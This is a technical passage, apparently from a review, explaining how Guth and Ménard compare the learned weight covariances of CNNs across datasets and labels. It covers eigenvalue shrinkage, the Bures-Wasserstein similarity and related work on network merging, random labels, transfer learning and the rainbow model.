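A sample of 128 neurons is too small to estimate a covariance in 640 dimensions accurately. Before training, every direction has the same true variance, which we can set to 1, but the eigenvalues computed from the sample are far from equal. In a large untrained layer, the non-zero eigenvalues fall between $(1-\sqrt{\gamma})^2$ and $(1+\sqrt{\gamma})^2$, where $\gamma$ is the number of inputs divided by the number of neurons. With equal numbers of inputs and neurons, $\gamma$ is 1 and the range is 0 to 4. With 640 inputs and 128 neurons, $\gamma$ is 5 and the range is about 1.5 to 10.5, while the other 512 eigenvalues are exactly 0. An eigenvalue of 9 in this layer is therefore not enough to show learning, because random weights alone could produce it.

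Guth and Ménard separate learning from chance with the spiked covariance model. It treats the true covariance as the sum of an identity matrix, left over from the random start, and a limited number of "spikes", which are directions to which training has added variance. If training adds variance $\ell$ along a direction, the true eigenvalue is $1 + \ell$. In a large sample with ratio $\gamma$, the measured eigenvalue is higher:

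$$\lambda = (1+\ell)\left(1+\frac{\gamma}{\ell}\right) \qquad \text{if } \ell > \sqrt{\gamma}.$$

A weaker spike disappears among the eigenvalues that chance produces. Setting $\ell = \sqrt{\gamma}$ gives the cut-off, $(1+\sqrt{\gamma})^2$. Solving the equation for $\ell$ gives the correction that Guth and Ménard apply to each eigenvalue, known as eigenvalue shrinkage:

$$\lambda \longmapsto \begin{cases} \dfrac{\lambda-1-\gamma}{2} + \sqrt{\left(\dfrac{\lambda+1-\gamma}{2}\right)^2 - \lambda} & \text{if } \lambda > (1+\sqrt{\gamma})^2, \\[2ex] 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

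For $\gamma = 1$ and an eigenvalue of 6.25, the first term is 2.125 and the square root is 1.875, so the corrected value is 4. The corrected value jumps at the cut-off of 4, so an eigenvalue of 3.9 becomes 0 and one of 4.1 becomes about 1.37.

Factorising the network makes this problem worse, because each input channel becomes ten inputs. Apart from the first layer, each layer in VGG-11 has either as many neurons as input channels or twice as many, so $\gamma$ is 10 or 5 and the cut-off is 17.3 or 10.5. When $\gamma$ is 5, the method can detect a direction only if training adds more than 2.2 times the starting variance along it. Two networks could therefore share many weakly learned directions that the method would not detect.

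Shrinkage corrects the eigenvalues but leaves the eigenvectors as they were, and chance affects those too. By a standard result for the spiked model, the squared cosine between a measured eigenvector and the true one is

$$\frac{1-\gamma/\ell^2}{1+\gamma/\ell}.$$

This is also roughly the expected cosine between the measured eigenvectors of two networks that share a true direction, since their errors are independent. For a spike of 4, it is 0.75 when $\gamma$ is 1 and 0.31 when $\gamma$ is 5. With $\gamma$ still at 5, a spike of 20 raises it to 0.79. So even if the neurons of two networks came from the same population, only their strongest directions would appear to match.

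The model also assumes that training leaves the random part of the weights unchanged. Guth and Ménard help to ensure this by training without weight decay, a common technique that steadily shrinks all the weights, including the random part. In the small network in Bonner Lab's tutorial, only the largest eigenvalues stand out from the random range, as expected, with about 50 in the first layer and 15 in the second. But Guth and colleagues found hardly any of the random range in ResNet-18, so the correction has a weaker basis there than in networks with fixed spatial filters.

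### Effective rank and overlap

After shrinkage, most eigenvalues are 0 and the rest estimate how much the layer has learned along each direction. Guth and Ménard summarize how widely the learning is spread with the effective rank,

$$r_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\sum_k k\,\lambda_k}{\sum_k \lambda_k},$$

where $\lambda_1$ is the largest eigenvalue, $\lambda_2$ the next, and so on. This is the average rank, with each rank weighted by its eigenvalue. For eigenvalues of 4, 2, 1 and 1, it is (4 × 1 + 2 × 2 + 1 × 3 + 1 × 4) / 8 = 1.875.

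The effective rank is lower than the number of learned directions, so its name can mislead. For example, ten equal eigenvalues give an effective rank of 5.5. The measure works well for comparing layers, but directions beyond that rank can still matter.

Two layers can have the same effective rank and nothing else in common. To compare the directions themselves, Guth and Ménard use the Bures-Wasserstein distance. Imagine two clouds of neurons, each with a bell-shaped distribution. The squared distance is the smallest average squared movement that would turn one cloud into the other. Dividing out the overall size of the clouds gives a cosine:

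$$\cos\theta(C_1, C_2) = \frac{\lVert C_1^{1/2}C_2^{1/2}\rVert_1}{\sqrt{\operatorname{tr}C_1\,\operatorname{tr}C_2}}.$$

Here $\operatorname{tr}$ is the trace, $C^{1/2}$ is the matrix whose square is $C$, and $\lVert\cdot\rVert_1$ is the sum of the singular values. The cosine is 1 if the two covariances are equal up to scale and 0 if they have no learned directions in common. If each layer has learned just one direction, this cosine is the absolute value of the ordinary cosine between the two directions.

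Suppose the first covariance has variance 4 along one axis and 1 along another, and the second has these values swapped. The square roots of the matrices have diagonals (2, 1) and (1, 2), and their product has diagonal (2, 2). The singular values of this product add up to 4 and both covariances have trace 5, so the cosine is 4/5 = 0.8. Halving every neuron's first weight and doubling its second would turn the first cloud into the second, with an average squared movement of 2.

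The measure thus gives a high value to layers that have learned the same directions to different degrees. The ordinary cosine between the two matrices, treated as lists of numbers, is only 8/17, or 0.47. Guth and Ménard's choice of measure suits their claim, which concerns directions more than strengths. But the value still falls when the strengths differ greatly. If the variances were 100 and 1, swapping them would lower the Bures-Wasserstein cosine to about 0.2.

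The order of the steps also matters. Without shrinkage, both covariances would contain the identity matrix left over from random initialization, so even two networks that had learned nothing would look very similar.

### From a cosine to a score

Even after shrinkage, unrelated layers overlap somewhat by chance, and they overlap more when they have learned more directions. If two layers have each learned 6 equally strong directions, chosen at random in 640 dimensions, the expected cosine is about 0.08. With 60 directions each, it is about 0.26. Deeper layers in Guth and Ménard's networks learn more directions, so raw cosines would be hard to compare across depth.

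They therefore rescale the cosine between two reference points:

$$S = \frac{c - c_{\text{low}}}{c_{\text{high}} - c_{\text{low}}}.$$

Here $c$ is the cosine between the two networks' covariances, $C_1$ and $C_2$.

For the lower point, $c_{\text{low}}$, they randomly rotate the first covariance and take the cosine between the result and the original. The rotation keeps the eigenvalues but scrambles the directions. For the upper point, $c_{\text{high}}$, they simulate a layer with the same learned covariance by drawing as many random neurons as the real layer has from a Gaussian distribution, whose covariance is $C_1$ plus the starting variance in every direction. They then compute the covariance of these neurons, shrink its eigenvalues and take the cosine between the result and $C_1$. A normalised score of 0 therefore means that the second layer resembles the first no more than a randomly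 rotated copy would, and a score of 1 means that it resembles the first as closely as the simulated layer does.

How strong the earlier example's cosine of 0.8 is as evidence depends on the lower reference point. If the layer had only two dimensions, 0.8 would be unremarkable, since a random rotation gives about 0.9 on average and the worst case is swapping the two axes. If the same two directions were the only ones learned in 640 dimensions, a random rotation would give about 0.04, so 0.8 would be strong evidence that the layers had learned the same pair.

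The upper point is probably set a little too high. The imaginary layer differs from $C_1$ by one round of sampling noise, but two real networks with neurons from a single population differ by two, because $C_1$ and $C_2$ are both estimated from a limited number of neurons. For one spike of 4 with $\gamma = 1$, the formula above gives a cosine of 0.75 between two such networks and 0.87 between a layer and its imaginary copy. Ignoring the small chance overlap, the two networks would score 0.87 instead of 1. With $\gamma = 5$, they would score only 0.55.

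This is another reason to use the score between two networks trained on the same pictures as the ceiling. That score is subject to the same two rounds of noise as the score between networks trained on different pictures, so it is a fairer limit than 1. The reference points depend only on $C_1$, so swapping the two networks can change the score somewhat.

### Reading the eigenvector plots

Guth and Ménard also compare individual eigenvectors in square plots. Each cell gives the cosine between one eigenvector from the first network and one from the second, after alignment. They ignore the cosine's sign because an eigenvector and its negative describe the same direction. Both axes order the eigenvectors from largest eigenvalue to smallest, and an arrow marks the effective rank. Two networks that had learned the same directions in the same order would produce a dark diagonal line.

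A cell is white if the cosine is $1/\sqrt{d}$, the typical level for two random directions in $d$ dimensions, and black if it is at least five times that. For $d = 640$, the chance level is about 0.04, so a cell is already black at a cosine of about 0.2. Two directions with that cosine are 79 degrees apart, not far from perpendicular, yet their cell is the same shade as one for a perfect match.

The threshold also falls with depth. The table uses the standard numbers of channels in VGG-11, with ten frozen filters per input channel.

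| Input channels | Neurons | Inputs per neuron, $d$ | $\gamma$ | Shrinkage cut-off | Cosine at which a cell is black |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 128 | 640 | 5 | 10.5 | 0.20 |
| 128 | 256 | 1,280 | 5 | 10.5 | 0.14 |
| 256 | 256 | 2,560 | 10 | 17.3 | 0.10 |
| 256 | 512 | 2,560 | 5 | 10.5 | 0.10 |
| 512 | 512 | 5,120 | 10 | 17.3 | 0.07 |

Equally dark panels can thus represent a much weaker match in a deep layer than in an early one.

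Black cells are still good evidence that a match is real. For random directions, the cosine would exceed five times the chance level less than once in a million cells. Two networks can also have a lot in common even if the cosine in each cell is low, because small disturbances can mix eigenvectors whose eigenvalues are nearly equal. Suppose two layers share the same 25 directions, all with equal variance. The eigenvectors of each network could then be any 25 perpendicular axes in that space, and a typical cosine between axes from the two sets is $1/\sqrt{25} = 0.2$. The plot would show a mostly dark block, 25 cells wide, with no clear diagonal. The squared cosines in each row would add up to 1, because each of the first network's axes lies entirely in the space spanned by the second's.

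A dark block could come from a complete match between two sets of directions or from a weak match between many pairs. The normalised score distinguishes these cases better because it compares the whole covariances and does not depend on how the axes are mixed.

### Matching neurons one to one

Another group of methods matches each neuron in one network with a neuron in the other. Researchers usually use these methods to merge two networks by averaging their weights, which fails badly if the neurons are in a different order. In the two tiny networks described earlier, which have the same hidden neurons in opposite orders, the weights $(1, -1)$ and $(-1, 1)$ average to zero, so the merged network would return 0 for every input. If we first swap the second network's hidden neurons, along with the weights on their outputs, the two networks become identical and averaging leaves their weights unchanged.

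*Git Re-Basin* (Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa, 2022) introduced three algorithms that find such a reordering for full-sized networks. To test a reordering, one can measure the loss, the error that training is meant to reduce, along a straight line between the two sets of weights. If the loss rises between the two ends, there is a barrier. After reordering one of two ResNets trained independently on CIFAR-10, Ainsworth and colleagues found no barrier between them. They believed this was the first such result for ResNets.

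"Git Re-Basin" argues that separately trained networks often end up in nearly the same low-loss region, or basin, once their neurons are put in the same order. It also gives a counterexample, so this doesn't always happen. If there is no loss barrier between two networks after their neurons are matched, their averaged weights work about as well as the originals. This could be true even if many pairs matched only loosely, so it doesn't prove that every neuron has a close match in the other network.

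To merge more than two networks, Git Re-Basin uses a method called MergeMany, which repeatedly reorders each network to match the average of the others. But *Robustness and Regularization in Hierarchical Re-Basin* (2025) points out that the average of unaligned networks may not lie in a low-loss basin, so it makes a poor target. The paper proposes merging networks in pairs, then merging the results in pairs, which takes three stages for eight networks. Guth and Ménard mostly avoid this problem because they compare two networks at a time. When Guth and colleagues average the covariances of many networks, they first rotate each one to match the activations of a reference network.

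One clear advantage of reordering over rotation is that it leaves the network's output exactly the same. The ReLU acts on each neuron separately, so reordering the neurons before or after it gives the same result. Rotating before the ReLU can give a different result from rotating after it. Rotating (1, −1) by 45 degrees and then applying the ReLU gives (1.41, 0), but applying the ReLU first and then rotating gives (0.71, 0.71). Guth and Ménard can use a rotation to compare two networks, but rotating a layer's neurons inside a ReLU network would in general change the function it computes.

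The argument for allowing rotation, rather than only reordering, is that a neuron in one network may have no close match in the other. This can happen even when each network's neurons are a random sample from the same population, particularly in many dimensions. Guth and colleagues cite an earlier proof that, for a layer of random neurons, the error left after the best reordering shrinks as the layer gets wider, but more slowly the more input dimensions there are. They prove that with rotation the rate doesn't depend on the number of input dimensions. Their guarantee is still weak. At best, halving the squared error takes 16 times as many neurons, and for the activations they measured, the guaranteed rate is close to zero, although the error still fell in their experiments.

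Comparing networks is harder when they have learned to recognise different classes, because some neurons in one may detect features that the other doesn't. In *ZipIt!* (2023), George Stoica, Daniel Bolya and colleagues found that reordering and averaging, which works for networks trained on the same task, does much worse for networks trained on separate tasks. Their method can also combine two similar features within the same network, and it can stop merging at a chosen layer and keep both networks' later layers. These changes improved the merged networks considerably. Guth and Ménard's method can handle unmatched features without these changes. If a tenth of each layer's learned variance lies along directions that the other layer lacks, and everything else matches, the Bures-Wasserstein cosine is 0.9.

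## What the comparison found across datasets and labels

Guth and Ménard trained one network design, a factorised VGG with frozen spatial filters, on different datasets and labels, and compared the results using the score and the eigenvector plots. In a range of layers, the leading directions of the channel weights were similar across all the datasets, though less so in layers closer to the classifier. Networks trained on random labels were also similar to one another, but had little in common with networks trained on the true labels.

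### The training runs

The training sets were CIFAR-10, its first five classes (CIFAR5), CIFAR-100, ImageNet, and two ImageNet subsets with no classes in common, ImageNet100a and ImageNet100b. Each subset has 100 classes, judging by its name. All images were 32 by 32 pixels, although an appendix lists 224-pixel crops for ImageNet and its subsets. A standard run made 90 passes through the training set. The learning rate started at 0.005 and fell by a factor of ten every 30 passes.

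The networks made the same number of passes through their training data, but ImageNet has about 1.28 million training pictures and CIFAR5 has 25,000. If the batch size was also the same, an ImageNet network received about 50 times as many weight updates as a CIFAR5 network. A network with fewer updates may seem to have learned fewer directions only because more of them fall below the shrinkage cut-off.

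Guth and Ménard take as their ceiling the similarity between two ImageNet networks that differ only in their random starting weights. This ceiling is probably too high for the smaller datasets. Two CIFAR5 networks would have weaker learned directions that stand out less from the noise, so they might fall short of the ceiling even when compared with each other. A fairer test would train two networks on every dataset and use the similarity between them as that dataset's ceiling.

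Guth and Ménard trained such a pair on CIFAR-10 to illustrate alignment, but they show only its eigenvector plots and a test of how accuracy depends on the number of directions kept. In that test, almost all of the accuracy came from the directions in which the two networks detectably matched. The network therefore relies mostly on these shared directions to classify pictures.

### Agreement between datasets

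For every pair of datasets, the leading directions are strongly similar over what Guth and Ménard call "an appreciable range of layers". The similarity scores decline steadily with depth, but some shared structure remains at most layers. Apart from one value for random labels, they report the scores only as curves without error bars, so small differences between pairs of datasets mean little.

The effective rank grew with depth, so deeper layers had learned more directions. It was also higher for datasets with more classes or more varied pictures. The number of classes can't be the only cause, because the rank was higher for the ImageNet subsets than for CIFAR-100, which also has 100 classes. Guth and Ménard point out that the ImageNet pictures are more varied, but the subsets also contain about two and a half times as many pictures, so either the variety or the extra training could have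 raised the rank.

Agreement between networks is more impressive when their datasets differ more, and two ImageNet subsets can be similar even if they have no class in common. *How transferable are features in deep neural networks?* (Yosinski, Clune and colleagues, 2014) reports that 398 of the 1,000 ImageNet classes are animals, including 118 kinds of dog. A random set of 100 classes would therefore contain about 40 animals, including about 12 kinds of dog. Both networks thus had to learn to tell dog breeds apart, even though they never saw the same breed.

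The CIFAR datasets are also closely related. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 come from the same larger collection of small web pictures, and CIFAR5 is half of CIFAR-10. Comparisons between CIFAR and ImageNet are more informative because the pictures come from different collections, but shrinking the ImageNet photographs removed much of the detail that would have distinguished them from CIFAR's.

Guth and Ménard expected the agreement to fade with depth because the last layers have to suit the classes in each dataset. This is plausible, but the score could also fall because alignment tends to get worse in late layers and because the pictures have almost no spatial extent left by then. In a standard VGG-11, a 32 by 32 picture shrinks to a 4 by 4 grid by layer 5 and a 2 by 2 grid by layer 7. Both networks in the reference pair learned the same task, so specialisation can explain only the part of the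 decline that goes beyond the decline between those two.

The frozen spatial filters, which are the same in every network, may also contribute to the agreement. *Modelling and analysis of the 8 filters* found that a reduced ConvNeXt with eight fixed, idealised filters was almost as accurate on ImageNet as one that learned its own, so freezing the filters may not restrict the networks much. But a network can reach the same accuracy with different channel weights, so the filters could still influence which weights it learns.

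### Random labels

Guth and Ménard made two sets of random class labels, a and b, for the ImageNet pictures. They trained on these for 360 passes through the data instead of 90. The table compares the results.

| ImageNet networks compared | What differs | Similarity of channel weights |
|---|---|---|
| True labels, two runs | Random start | High; used as the reference level |
| Random labels a, two runs | Random start | High up to layer 5 |
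| Random labels a and random labels b | Labels and random start | High up to layer 5 |
| True labels and random labels | Labels, training length and random start | About 0.2 |

A score of 0.2 is above the chance level of 0, so networks trained on true labels and on random labels have some directions in common. But most of what they learned was different, and Guth and Ménard conclude that the two kinds of labels lead to distinct encodings.

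The difference in training length weakens this conclusion somewhat, because a network trained four times as long may move further from its starting point along more directions, whatever its labels. Guth and Ménard do not report a true-label network trained for 360 passes, which would have shown how much the extra time matters. They also don't report how many of the random labels the networks memorised.

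The agreement between labels a and b is more surprising, because the labels have nothing in common. But the two networks saw the same pictures, so this is agreement across labels, not across datasets. They also shared part of their task, because the training program mirrored and shifted the pictures at random while keeping their labels. Both networks therefore had to learn to treat the altered copies of a picture as the same picture.

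Maennel, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues (2020), in *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?*, avoided changes such as mirroring and shifting the pictures because they amount to a weak form of supervision. They still found that the first-layer weights follow the statistics of the pictures, whatever the labels. We should therefore expect some agreement between the weights of networks trained on different random labels, even without these changes.

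Guth and Ménard suggest that the type of encoding may depend only on the amount of label noise. They tested only networks trained with all or none of the labels random. Training networks with a quarter or half of the labels random would show whether one encoding gradually turns into the other.

### Do memorising networks resemble each other?

An earlier comparison of activations seems to contradict these results. Morcos, Raghu and Bengio (2018), in *Insights on representational similarity in neural networks with canonical correlation*, trained five networks on CIFAR-10 with the true labels and five with a single shared set of random labels. All ten reached a training loss near zero.

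Morcos and colleagues compared the networks using canonical correlation analysis. This method finds a weighted sum of the activations in one layer and a weighted sum in the other that rise and fall together across pictures. It then finds further pairs uncorrelated with the earlier ones. Their version averages the correlations, giving more weight to sums that account for more of the layer's activity, and subtracts the result from 1 to get a distance.

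In the early layers, all the networks were about equally similar to each other, regardless of their labels. In later layers, the networks trained on true labels were much more alike than the memorising networks, which were as different from each other as from the networks trained on true labels. At the output, all networks trained on the same labels gave nearly the same answers for the training pictures, but only those trained on true labels agreed on new pictures.

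Memorising networks form a group of their own in Guth and Ménard's results, but not in Morcos and colleagues' results. Guth and Ménard found that the weights of these networks are similar to each other and different from those of networks trained on true labels.

Part of the explanation may be that canonical correlation is unaffected by how strongly a layer responds along each direction. For example, suppose networks A and B each have a layer with two inputs, two neurons and no ReLU. If the neurons have weights (10, 0) and (0, 1) in A, and (1, 0) and (0, 10) in B, the activations are $(10x_1, x_2)$ in A and $(x_1, 10x_2)$ in B. Each activation in A is a multiple of one in B, so the canonical correlation distance is 0. But A's weights vary mainly along the first input and B's along the second, so the Bures-Wasserstein cosine between their covariances is only about 0.2. Networks trained on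 true and random labels could also have similar activations in their early layers, as Morcos and colleagues found, while their weights vary mainly along different directions.

This doesn't explain why the memorising networks differed so much from each other in later layers. Depth may account for some of it, since Guth and Ménard claim strong agreement between random-label networks only up to layer 5. Errors also build up differently, because a layer's activations carry the effects of every earlier layer, whereas Guth and Ménard realign the inputs at each layer and compare only that layer's weights. Their networks were also trained on random labels for 1.28 million pictures, compared with 50,000 in CIFAR-10, which may have left less room for different solutions.

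The two findings can therefore both be true, but neither group measured weights and activations in the same networks. Until someone does, it remains possible that the separate encoding for random labels depends on how Guth and Ménard trained their networks.

Other results from Morcos and colleagues suggest that training and design matter. They trained 200 networks of the same design on the true CIFAR-10 labels with various learning rates. The activations in the eighth layer fell into five clusters, which matched the learning rates. All the networks in Guth and Ménard's channel comparisons started with the same learning rate, so the agreement across datasets may hold only for networks trained in much the same way. Wider networks also had more similar activations, and groups with more similar activations had higher test accuracy. Guth and Ménard report channel comparisons for only one architecture,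 so it's unclear whether width has the same effect on weights.

### Does a shared encoding explain transfer learning?

Guth and Ménard write that their results explain the success of transfer learning "at a more fundamental level", but they didn't run a transfer experiment. If they are right, engineers should be able to reuse the layers that have similar weights across networks, but have more trouble reusing the rest.

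Yosinski and colleagues had tested the reuse of trained layers, layer by layer, ten years earlier. They split the 1,000 ImageNet classes at random into two halves and trained an eight-layer CNN on each. They copied the first few layers of one network into a new network, froze them, and trained the remaining layers on the other half. As a control, they copied layers from a network trained on the same half as the new one.

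The first two layers worked almost perfectly on the new classes. Copying three layers lowered accuracy slightly, and copying more lowered it further. The drop reached about 8 percentage points with all seven layers below the classifier copied. This is roughly what one would expect if networks shared an encoding in their early layers and specialised in later ones.

Specialisation can't be the whole explanation, because accuracy also fell in the control, where Yosinski and colleagues copied three to six layers from a network trained on the same classes. The drop was largest with four or five layers. They attribute it to co-adaptation, meaning that neurons in neighbouring layers had developed together and the new upper layers couldn't relearn how to work with the frozen ones. When the classes differed, co-adaptation caused most of the loss at layers 3 to 5, and specialisation caused most of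 it only at layers 6 and 7. Two middle layers could therefore have a perfect similarity score and still be hard to exchange.

Late layers can also be useful despite being specialised. When Yosinski and colleagues let the copied layers keep learning, the new networks outperformed networks trained from scratch by an average of 1.6 percentage points, and by 2.1 points when at least five layers were copied. If similar weights were the whole explanation, adding the more specialised layers should have helped less.

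Random halves of ImageNet are also an easy case for transfer. When Yosinski and colleagues put man-made objects in one half and natural ones in the other, the drop in accuracy with seven frozen layers rose from 8 to 25 percentage points. Guth and Ménard used random ImageNet subsets and don't report a comparison between man-made and natural objects, where the weights would probably agree less. Newer networks may transfer better across this split, since Babaiee and colleagues' ResNet-50 kept most of its accuracy in a similar test.

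Recent work on activations supports the general pattern but shows that depth isn't the only factor. In *Layer by layer, module by module*, Odonnat, Feofanov and colleagues (2026) studied a vision transformer, a network that divides a picture into patches and learns which patches to combine. The model was pretrained on ImageNet-21k, a larger version of ImageNet. They tested its layers on 11 other datasets with linear probes, which are simple classifiers that use the activations of one layer while the network stays fixed.

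The more the new pictures differed from the training pictures, the worse the last layers did, while intermediate layers held up better. After further training on the new dataset, the last layers were best again. Odonnat and colleagues had no direct measure of how different the datasets were, so they ranked them by the network's accuracy after this further training, which also depends on how hard each dataset is.

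On the original CIFAR-10 pictures, their best probe on the output of a transformer layer was 92% accurate. With speckle noise added, accuracy fell to 60%, although the classes were the same. Guth and Ménard mostly changed the classes and kept to small, clean photographs, so we can't tell from their results how well the shared encoding would suit pictures of a different quality.

*Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module* (2026) also found that the best layer to probe moves earlier as the new pictures differ more from the training pictures. It relates this to the "tunnel effect", in which late layers compress activations that a linear classifier could already separate, and lose information needed for other datasets. But late layers can also transfer well. In *Similarity of Processing Steps in Vision Model Representations* (2026), probes on CIFAR-100, food photographs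 and STL-10 (another set of object pictures) became more accurate with depth for every model except iGPT, which lost the relevant information roughly halfway through its layers.

These studies show where transfer works, but not whether similar weight covariances cause it. Maennel and colleagues came closer to testing this. They trained networks on CIFAR-10 images with random labels, rescaled the weights to their initial overall size, and then trained the networks on other CIFAR-10 images. This second training was usually faster than training from scratch, even when the new images had real labels. In a small CNN with one convolutional layer, new random filters with the same covariance as the trained ones sped up training almost as much.

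This result fits the idea that the transferable information is in the covariances. It also shows that networks can benefit from an encoding quite different from the one they would learn themselves, since Guth and Ménard found a similarity of only about 0.2 between encodings learned from true and random labels. The benefit was faster training, but in the examples Maennel and colleagues describe, final accuracy on new pictures was lower than without the random-label training. With some settings, the second round of training was also slower, because many neurons in the later layers had stopped responding to most pictures.

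In *Localizing Transfer Between Memorization Tasks*, Yu and Guth (2026) later tested the role of covariance in deeper networks. They measured how long a CNN with six convolutional layers took to memorise random labels for CIFAR-10 pictures after training on a different set of random labels. After about five passes of the earlier training, each additional pass shortened the later memorisation by about one pass. This remained roughly true when the two rounds used different pictures.

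To find out which part of the weights was responsible, they wrote each convolutional layer's weight matrix as $W = USV^{\top}$. With $n$ neurons, the covariance is

$$C = \frac{1}{n}W^{\top}W = \frac{1}{n}VS^2V^{\top},$$

which doesn't depend on $U$. They could therefore replace $U$ with its value before training and keep the covariance, or replace $S$ and $V$ and lose it. In both cases they realigned the layers so that each would still fit the one before it. Some of the time saving survived when they kept the covariance, and none survived when they reset it. With only the covariance, the saving was larger at first than with the full convolutional weights, but it soon stopped growing.

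Yu and Guth thus provide the best evidence that weight covariances contribute to transfer. But the network also learned faster after training on pictures made of random coloured pixels. For a range of training lengths, a pass through these pictures saved more than one pass of later training. Random pixels have none of the structure of photographs, so this speed-up can't depend on a shared encoding of natural images. The experiment also measured only how fast one small CNN memorised labels, and did not test accuracy on new pictures, which is what engineers usually want transfer learning to improve.

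Part of the benefit can also come from larger weights alone. In Yu and Guth's network, the last layer's weights grew about 24-fold during the first round of training on random labels. Copying only these weights saved time, but the saving disappeared when Yu and Guth scaled them back to their original size. Maennel and colleagues point to a similar effect in work by Maithra Raghu and colleagues on transfer from ImageNet to medical images, where copying simple statistics of the weights was enough to speed up training. Guth and Ménard trained no networks on medical or satellite images, so it is unknown whether such networks would share channel directions with networks trained on photographs.

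## What weight covariances capture and what shapes them

A weight covariance leaves out most of the detail in a layer. If that detail matters, two networks can have the same covariances and still behave differently. Guth and Ménard justify ignoring it with the rainbow model, which they developed with Gaspar Rochette and Stéphane Mallat and published in final form in the *Journal of Machine Learning Research* in October 2024. In its simplest form, the model implies that replacing a network's trained weights with random ones that have the same covariances would produce a network that works about as well.

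### Neurons as random draws

The rainbow model treats the neurons in a layer as independent draws from one probability distribution. Take a first layer with $n$ neurons, $w_1$ to $w_n$, and compare its activations for two images, $x$ and $y$:

$$k_n(x,y) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \text{ReLU}(w_i\cdot x)\,\text{ReLU}(w_i\cdot y).$$

This average depends less on the network's particular neurons as $n$ grows. Guth and colleagues prove that its squared error shrinks at least as fast as $1/n$, so quadrupling the number of neurons roughly halves the error. Two wide networks can therefore have no neurons in common and still give the same similarity for any two images, in which case their activations differ only by a rotation.

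The second layer receives these rotated activations. The model assumes that this layer's neurons also come from a distribution shared by all the networks, but are rotated in each network to match its inputs. The two rotations cancel, so the argument for the first layer applies again. Guth and colleagues prove that networks drawn from the same model all approach the same function as all their layers get wider. Errors add up across layers, so a deep network needs every layer to be wide.

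The proof assumes both the independence of the neurons and the rotation. Both hold before training, when the weights are random, but according to Guth and colleagues, whether training preserves them is an open problem.

In the Gaussian version, each layer's distribution is a bell curve in many dimensions, centred on zero. A covariance matrix $C$ describes such a distribution completely, and the layer's weights can be written as

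$$W = G\,C^{1/2},$$

where the entries of $G$ are independent random numbers. The factor $C^{1/2}$ keeps the few input directions that the layer has learned and shrinks the others. $G$ then mixes what remains at random. The eigenvectors of $C$ are the learned features, and the individual neurons are random combinations of them.

For a layer with ReLUs, a standard formula gives the value that $k_n$ approaches:

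$$k(x,y) = \frac{\lVert z_x\rVert\,\lVert z_y\rVert}{2\pi}\big(\sin\theta + (\pi-\theta)\cos\theta\big).$$

Here $z_x$ is $C^{1/2}$ times the layer's input for image $x$, and $\theta$ is the angle between $z_x$ and $z_y$. The right-hand side has no terms for individual neurons, so in a wide Gaussian network the covariances and the final classifier fix the whole function.

This depends on the weights following a bell curve. The four neurons used earlier to introduce the covariance, (2, 2), (−2, −2), (1, −1) and (−1, 1), have variances of 2.5 and a covariance of 1.5. So does a second layer with neurons (2.12, 0.71), (0.71, 2.12), (−2.12, −0.71) and (−0.71, −2.12). For the inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1), the average product before the ReLU is 1.5 in both layers. After the ReLU it is 1 in the first layer and 0.75 in the second, while the formula for Gaussian neurons gives 0.85. The covariance is therefore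 always enough to calculate the dot products before the ReLU, but calculating those after it also requires the shape of the distribution.

### Sampling new networks from the covariances

Guth and colleagues tested the Gaussian version on scattering networks, which are CNNs whose spatial filters are all fixed wavelets (small wave-like patterns at different scales and angles). Each layer applies five wavelets to every input channel, and training changes only how the layer mixes the results. With seven hidden layers, the trained network reached 92% accuracy on CIFAR-10, slightly better than the 91% of ResNet-20, a common small CNN.

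To sample a new network, they estimated each layer's weight covariance from a single trained network. They drew random first-layer weights using the first layer's covariance, then aligned the new layer's activations with the trained network's on the training images. They used the resulting rotation to put the second layer's covariance into the new network's coordinates, drew the second layer's weights, and repeated the process for each later layer. For the classifier, they either rotated the trained network's classifier to fit the new network or trained a new one on the sampled layers.

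| Scattering network on CIFAR-10, at the largest width tested | Accuracy on new pictures |
|---|---|
| Trained | 92% |
| Sampled from the covariances, classifier retrained | 89% |
| Sampled from the covariances, classifier rotated to fit | 85% |

At small widths, the sampled networks performed much worse than the trained networks. This gap narrowed with width, as the model predicts.

It is harder to say how much of the 85% or 89% comes from the learned covariances. Guth and colleagues compare these figures with those of similar methods that learn no weights below the classifier, most of which score below 83%. But they cite a 2020 result of 90% for an untrained method that corresponds to an infinitely wide CNN. The fairest baseline would be the same scattering network with random weights in every layer and a retrained classifier. Without that baseline, the experiment shows that discarding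 everything except the covariances reduces accuracy only a little, but not how much further accuracy would fall if the covariances were discarded too.

Other measurements support the Gaussian description of these networks. Guth and colleagues trained 50 of them and undid the stretching of the weights using one shared covariance per layer, rotated to fit each network. If the Gaussian model were exact, only random numbers would remain. Along single directions, the weights followed a bell curve fairly closely. The share of eigenvalues outside the range expected from chance was 2% in layer 2, 4% in layer 4 and 8% in layer 6. The layer 6 share was over 25% before they undid the stretching.

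They also followed individual neurons during training. Along each leading eigenvector, the neurons spread out, but their positions relative to each other hardly changed. Training therefore did little more than stretch the original random cloud:

$$W_{\text{trained}} \approx W_{\text{initial}}\,C^{1/2}.$$

This would explain why the neurons still look like random draws after training, since they started as draws from a Gaussian distribution, and stretching a Gaussian gives another Gaussian.

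The Gaussian description fails for harder tasks. Guth and colleagues found it "inadequate at widths used in practice" when they repeated the analysis on scattering networks trained on ImageNet. They note that other researchers have found neurons in ImageNet networks that specialise in recognisable things, which random draws from a single Gaussian wouldn't produce. They suggest using a mixture of several Gaussians instead. A single Gaussian also can't reproduce the learned spatial filters of ordinary CNNs, which are tuned to particular angles and frequencies.

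Guth and Ménard rely on the sampling result when they compare networks across datasets, writing that covariances "can be sufficient to generate new networks with similar performance". But they did not sample new networks from the covariances of their VGG networks. The VGG networks resemble scattering networks in some ways. Their spatial filters are frozen, and they use each filter and its negative before the ReLU, which is equivalent to keeping the filter's output and its absolute value. The scattering networks also combine an absolute value with the original signal. However, many of the VGG comparisons involve ImageNet, where the Gaussian version had already failed, although the VGG networks used smaller images.

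Their test of how accuracy depends on the number of directions kept doesn't fill this gap. It removes the weights outside the leading directions but leaves each neuron's position within them unchanged, whereas a sampled network keeps only the overall spread along those directions. We therefore know that the leading directions matter in VGG networks, but not that the covariance contains most of what these networks have learned. Two VGG networks with the same covariances could combine the shared directions in different ways.

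### How a layer's inputs shape its weights

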